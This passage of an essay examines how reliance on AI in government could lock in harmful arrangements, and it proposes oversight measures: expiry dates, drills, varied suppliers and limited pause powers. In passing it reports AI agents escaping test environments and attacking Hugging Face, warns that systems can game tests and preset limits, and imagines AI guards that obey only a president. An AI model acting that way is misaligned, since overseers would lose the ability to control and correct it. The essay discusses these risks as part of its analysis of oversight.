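Walker and colleagues also suggested that a society's ability to transform depends on novelty, diverse skills and occupations, trust, strong and varied institutions, and communication between scales and with systems elsewhere. They acknowledged that they were speculating. Support from larger systems, which Folke and colleagues emphasised, belongs on the same list. Neither group was writing about AI, so the effects in the table are inferences.

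| Attribute | How AI in government could weaken it | How AI in government could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Models trained on past decisions favour familiar options | Officials can generate and compare many more designs |
| Diversity of skills | Agencies stop hiring people for work that AI does | Small agencies get expertise they could never afford |
| Trust | People suspect that nobody answers for a decision | Citizens can use AI to check official claims |
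| Variety of institutions | Separate agencies come to rely on the same few models | Local governments can afford to run their own schemes |
| Communication across scales | Automatic summaries leave out unusual complaints | Officials can read reports in any language and number |
| Support across scales | No national office has spare staff to lend | Savings from automation can pay for local experiments |

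A government could lose some of these without noticing. Two regulators with different names and laws seem to provide variety, but if both use the same model to assess evidence, they will tend to make the same mistakes. A minister who reads a summary of 10,000 complaints learns more than one who reads 50 letters, unless the summary leaves out the unusual complaint that would have revealed a new fault.

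People need to trust one another to attempt a large change whose results they cannot foresee. But in the model by Qiu and colleagues, trust between people and a shared AI adviser locks in false beliefs. A society could therefore have too little trust among its people and too much between them and the AI.

Whether most of these effects are helpful or harmful depends on how governments buy and use AI. Governments could require regulators to use different models from the organisations they regulate, keep raw complaints alongside the summaries, and spend part of what they save on people with unusual expertise. These small administrative decisions are much easier to make before reliance on AI weakens people's ability to insist on them.

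### Whether it would last

History gives plenty of reason to doubt that any arrangement is permanent. MacAskill himself lists what has kept societies changing: rivalry, new technology, natural disasters, leaders' mistakes, rebellion and death. His argument holds only if advanced AI weakens nearly all of them.

As long as rival powers remain, people living under a bad arrangement can see a better one elsewhere, and their government may lose ground to countries that have it. This rivalry would end if one power came to dominate the world. It would also matter much less if defence became so much easier than attack that rivals could no longer conquer one another. Castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage, but attackers eventually overcame it. Rivalry helps much less against dependence on AI, and may even deepen it, because a country that gave up AI alone could fall behind.

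Rulers would also face the problem that Rost describes for regulators. If tests can't show how an AI system will behave, a dictator can't be sure that the AGI guarding his constitution interprets it as he does, and any misreading would be repeated in every stored copy. OpenAI's trouble in keeping its agents inside their test environments in 2026 suggests that developers can't yet ensure that AI systems behave as intended. But losing control of the AGI wouldn't necessarily free anyone, and might leave society stuck with goals that nobody had chosen.

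Outside shocks could also break up a rigid order. Walker and colleagues describe an adaptive cycle in which a system grows, then ties up more of its resources and becomes less flexible. Eventually it collapses and reorganises, which makes new arrangements possible. On this view, an AI-run order would become easier to topple as it became more rigid. But MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage most environmental shocks. If so, a pattern drawn from earlier societies and ecosystems might no longer hold.

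If the pattern holds, it implies only that a transformation will eventually be forced, possibly after a very long wait. MacAskill is concerned with effects that last about as long as civilisation does, and evidence against permanence counts heavily against those. That evidence matters much less to people who would have to live through 40 years of a harmful arrangement.

### Using AI to keep change possible

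The founders of an AI-enforced order could keep it open to change. MacAskill allows that the values people lock in may include instructions for revising them. An AI system could protect an amendment procedure, enforce expiry dates on emergency powers, or refuse to help a government cancel an election.

The FDA lets makers of medical devices that use AI agree with it in advance on a range of later changes, and anything outside that range needs a new review. Rost considers this the most transferable innovation among his cases, though he warns that a system able to game its tests could also game limits set in advance. A parliament could apply the same principle to AI in public administration by letting agencies make routine updates and reserving larger ones for its own vote. People or courts that can work without the AI would have to decide which updates were routine, so that the AI did not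 determine its own limits.

A right to amend the rules is of little use if people can't work out what they want instead, and AI may be able to help them do so. In an experiment by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in 2024, small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on divisive political questions, and an AI system drafted statements that each group might agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This is evidence that AI can help people deliberate, but agreeing on a statement is much easier than designing an institution. A mediator that is good at finding common ground might also reduce the variety of opinion that a society needs when the agreed view turns out to be wrong.

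Sahoo proposes guarding against this with many separate forums, in different regions, sectors and generations, where AI supplies information and points out consequences but people deliberate. Nobody has tested this approach on the scale Sahoo has in mind.

Older methods, such as scenario writing, could also benefit. In the lake district of northern Wisconsin, a group of residents and scientists wrote four scenarios for the region's future. In one it became a tourist theme park, and in another the population fell and the region slowly reorganised around the initiatives of local tribes. According to Walker and colleagues, people had found it hard to think about transformation because so many things were changing at once. The scenarios made the possibilities easier to grasp, and local media coverage set off a lively debate about what to do.

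A tax authority could use AI to explore alternatives far more thoroughly, by drafting several simpler tax systems and estimating what each would cost a nurse, a farmer or a small shop. If one model wrote every scenario, however, it might leave out one in which the authority managed without that model. Staff and taxpayers could avoid this by sketching the alternatives themselves before using AI to work out the details.

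## Deciding how much change is needed before the answer is known

By running an exercise with the models switched off, a tax authority can learn whether it could still manage without AI, but not whether it will ever have to. By the time that is clear, the people who could have made the change may have left. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908 a government could have altered the car's design and use with little trouble, but nobody could foresee lead in petrol or polluted cities. The harms are now well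 known, but so many other things depend on the car that it is hard to change.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve this. He followed Popper in expecting every decision to contain errors, and advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes should be quick and cheap to find and undo, and do little damage in the meantime. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling explain some practical rules that follow from this. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, the option with low fixed costs is safer, because less money is lost if it turns out to be wrong. Many small units are also easier to change than a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure.

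Suppose an exam board wants AI to mark school essays. It could sign a ten-year contract, let its human markers go and use AI for every subject from the first summer. Or it could start with one subject on a one-year contract, and have people re-mark a random tenth of the essays before results day. Under the second plan, the board would probably find a serious marking fault within days and could correct the grades before any university relied on them. If the AI turned out to be useless, the board would lose a year's fee and call its markers back. But this plan costs more per essay, and if the AI is good, most subjects have to wait for it.

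Croy objects that a decision-maker can't tell how much of this protection is needed without some idea of the errors to come. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew it would need monitoring. Similarly, the exam board's re-marking will catch essays with the wrong grade, but it won't reveal that pupils have started writing in whatever style the AI rewards unless somebody thinks to look for that. Croy concludes that prediction is possible to some degree, and that developers should make sure some of the options they pursue are easy to correct, instead of requiring this of every technology. The exam board could do this by leaving a few subjects with human markers.

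### Two ways to be wrong

If a society only makes adjustments when the regime itself is at fault, the harm continues, though each repair may look like progress. Dependence on AI may also grow in the meantime, which makes the eventual change harder. If the society changes the regime when adjustment would have been enough, it goes through unnecessary disruption, gives up some benefits of AI, and takes on the untested faults of a new arrangement.

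The second error can be harder to discover. If a country takes AI out of its banks and no disaster follows, supporters will say that the change prevented one, and nobody can test that claim. When a society wrongly adjusts, the harm continues, and people can notice it unless it is too diffuse. Collingridge's advice therefore favours trying adjustment first, but only while a larger change remains possible. If the society loses the ability to make that change, it can't undo the error of wrongly adjusting, so it may be worth giving something up to keep the larger change available.

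### What the option is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows what determines whether it is worth keeping a change of regime possible. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a society has made a mistake with AI that only a change of regime can fix. The society loses 100 units if the mistake stands and 20 if it changes the regime. It also loses 3 units by keeping the change possible, whether or not it ever makes the change.

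If the change is sure to work, the option is worth

0.05 × (100 − 20) = 4

This is more than 3, so the option pays. If the change works only half the time, it prevents an average loss of 50 but still costs 20, so the option is worth

0.05 × (50 − 20) = 1.5

and isn't worth its price. The table gives the value for other chances.

| Chance that only regime change can fix the mistake | Change works 50% of the time | Works 80% of the time | Always works |
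|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 8 |

These values hold only if the society never changes its regime unnecessarily. Suppose it changes regime in 5% of the cases where adjustment would have been enough. The expected loss from these false alarms is 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.95, which reduces the option's value from 4 to 3.05, barely enough to justify acquiring it. If the false alarm rate is 10%, the value falls to 2.1 and the option is no longer worth acquiring. Better evidence about when adjustment has failed can therefore matter as much as a better plan for the change.

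This calculation leaves out several things that could reverse the answer. The loss from a mistake that locks in for generations might be far more than 100. If it were 1,000, the option would be worth 24 even if the change worked only half the time. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a change of regime is least likely to succeed in the societies that need it, so an estimate based on ordinary reforms would be too optimistic. The option also loses value over time if nobody maintains it. Some of the 3 may bring other benefits, since staff who can mark essays by hand also catch the AI's errors.

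The sum also doesn't show who would bear the losses. Taxpayers and customers would bear the 3 now. Much of the 20 would fall on workers and firms that had organised themselves around the old arrangement, and the 100 might fall on children, or on people in other countries, who had no say. Adding the figures together treats a loss to a shareholder as equal to one of the same size to someone whose benefits have stopped. Collingridge would also have objected to the 5%, because he thought people deciding about a new technology can't know such probabilities. That is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the result literally. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about.

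### Measures that keep a larger change possible

A law or contract with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, so its supporters have to make their case again. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators broad powers to demand business records until the end of 2005, then renewed them several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using them to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. When the next deadline came in 2015, Congress had to reform the powers or lose them, and it ended the bulk collection. Deadlines take up legislators' time, and a supplier that may lose its contract next year will probably charge more. They can also become a formality, because if the exam board has no markers left when its contract ends, it will have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

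Regular drills can keep people ready to take over. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often. Drills take money and working time, and people may become good only at the drill itself. In an experiment published in 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise. An exam board should therefore sometimes switch its AI off without warning the markers. Even good drills may not fully prevent the loss of skill that comes with using AI.

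Variety among suppliers helps when one of them fails or has to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls. A customer with no other supplier would have been stranded. Variety among governments also lets people compare different rules. Since the 1960s, federal law has let California seek permission to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and other states can copy them. But complying with more than one set of rules costs companies money. A higher authority can also withdraw such permission, as Congress and President Trump did in 2025 for several of California's newest standards. And if all the suppliers offer AI, having several of them does not preserve a way of working without it.

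Limits on the use of AI in oversight bodies would help courts, auditors and regulators reach judgements without relying on the kind of system they are judging. In guidance issued in December 2023, senior judges in England and Wales advised their colleagues against using AI chatbots for legal research and analysis. Their concern was unreliable tools rather than independence, but the guidance shows that an institution can set such a limit. Limits would slow the work, perhaps severely. An inspector who reads records without AI may be unable to follow thousands of AI agents that exchange messages day and night. The limit could also fail without anyone noticing if staff ignored it, or if the evidence had already passed through AI before it reached them. A narrower rule may work better. It would let inspectors use AI to search, but require them to examine a random sample of the original records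 themselves and make the final decision.

The last measure is a tested ability to pause. Stopping a system gives people time to find out what is wrong before the damage grows. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, but the design matters. China introduced a circuit-breaker rule on 4 January 2016, and it closed the market early twice in four days. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, and regulators suspended the rule that week. AI developers who expected a pause might similarly rush to finish a training run. Users also lose whatever the system was doing for them during a pause. The training pauses of 2026 did not test whether hospitals could manage without AI. A health service could find out by switching off its AI in one region at a time, with extra staff on duty in case patients were at risk.

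### The proposals to gain time

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for something like this ability for the whole frontier. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, according to thezvi's reprint in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

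They asked for government help because competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the slowdown to begin. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this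 difficult. Last, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. With current models to study, he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a lot to gain from favorable rules. This is a good reason to keep Amodei from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is wrong.

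Verification is harder. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

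Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker measure than a limit on the speed of AI development.

Some companies went ahead with parts of the plan. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. OpenAI promised similar access, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the companies have not given evaluators everything "employee-like access" suggests, partly to protect trade secrets.

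On 30 November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says it has used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that developers can use extra time well, though the figure is Anthropic's own and many of the issues may have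 been minor.

Critics doubted this would be enough. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so regulators might approve dangerous work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked many of the proposals but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a halt to advanced development until federal rules are in place.

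CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies in the voluntary White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. According to Punto Informatico, a law is more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, though Trump could veto it.

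All of these proposals would mainly help adjustment, because they would give developers and regulators more time to test each model. They would help prepare for a change of regime only if somebody used the time to design and try out alternatives. Like a halt, slower frontier development would do little for organisations that already depend on existing models.

### Keeping emergency powers from becoming the danger

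A government that can stop AI systems in an emergency might also stop them for worse reasons. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complaining that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Le Pogam has an interest as a developer, but his point is still serious. Officials could use a power to pause AI in disputes like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, or to pressure a company whose chatbot criticised them.

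Most of the measures described above don't need such a power. Drills, short contracts and varied suppliers spread the ability to change course among many organisations. The power to pause is the exception, but a legislature could limit it. Officials could order a stop but not take over a system or direct its use. The order would end after a few weeks unless legislators extended it, and a court could overturn it sooner. South Africa's constitution similarly ends states of emergency after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends them, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60% of its members. A similar rule for AI could let a minority end a pause that was still necessary, perhaps after heavy lobbying by the companies it affected.

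Such limits can work even against a president. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, members of parliament got past soldiers and police and voted to end it, and he gave way before morning. But many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. If AI systems had guarded the building and obeyed only the president, parliament's constitutional power to end martial law might have been useless. A legislature that creates a power to pause AI should therefore ensure that people outside the government can physically carry out or lift the pause.

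### Signs that adjustment is no longer enough

If the same harm returns after several different repairs, its cause probably lies outside what people repaired. One return is weak evidence, since the first repair may have been poor. But if an exam board has retrained its AI, changed supplier and rewritten its marking rules, and pupils are still learning to write for the machine, the cause is more likely to be the decision to mark by machine.

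Corrections that take longer and cost more are another sign. Collingridge used "entrenchment" to describe how a technology becomes hard to change because so much else depends on it. A regulator could record how long each correction takes and what it costs. If the time needed to fix similar faults rose from three months to twelve over a few years, the cause could be entrenchment, or only a shortage of staff, which more money would solve.

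Another sign is that people no longer consider some choices. Genus and Stirling explain that competition can narrow debate until rivals try only to improve the same technology. A ministry should worry if every bid for a public service relies on AI and nobody has asked for a price without it. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand seemed to prove the planners right. A government that buys more AI capacity than it needs, then finds uses for it, could make its own forecast come true.

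Experts may also stop disagreeing. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s one authority on lead dominated his field so thoroughly that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. If almost everyone qualified to judge an AI system works for its maker or relies on the system itself for that judgment, a lack of criticism is weak evidence that the system is sound.

If a drill shows that staff can't take over when the AI is off, the first response should be to train them, which is still adjustment. The case for a larger change is stronger if training fails too, if managers keep cancelling drills because the drills have become too disruptive, or if legislators pass a rule to reduce dependence on AI and then exempt one industry after another until the rule hardly applies to anyone.

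None of these signs proves that a change of regime is necessary, and officials defending a system can usually explain each one away. A legislature could make that harder by setting thresholds in advance. For example, it could require a public debate on alternatives, including at least one detailed design that doesn't rely on AI, whenever a service fails two drills in a row or the same serious fault returns a third time. The debate might still lead to the conclusion that another repair is enough.
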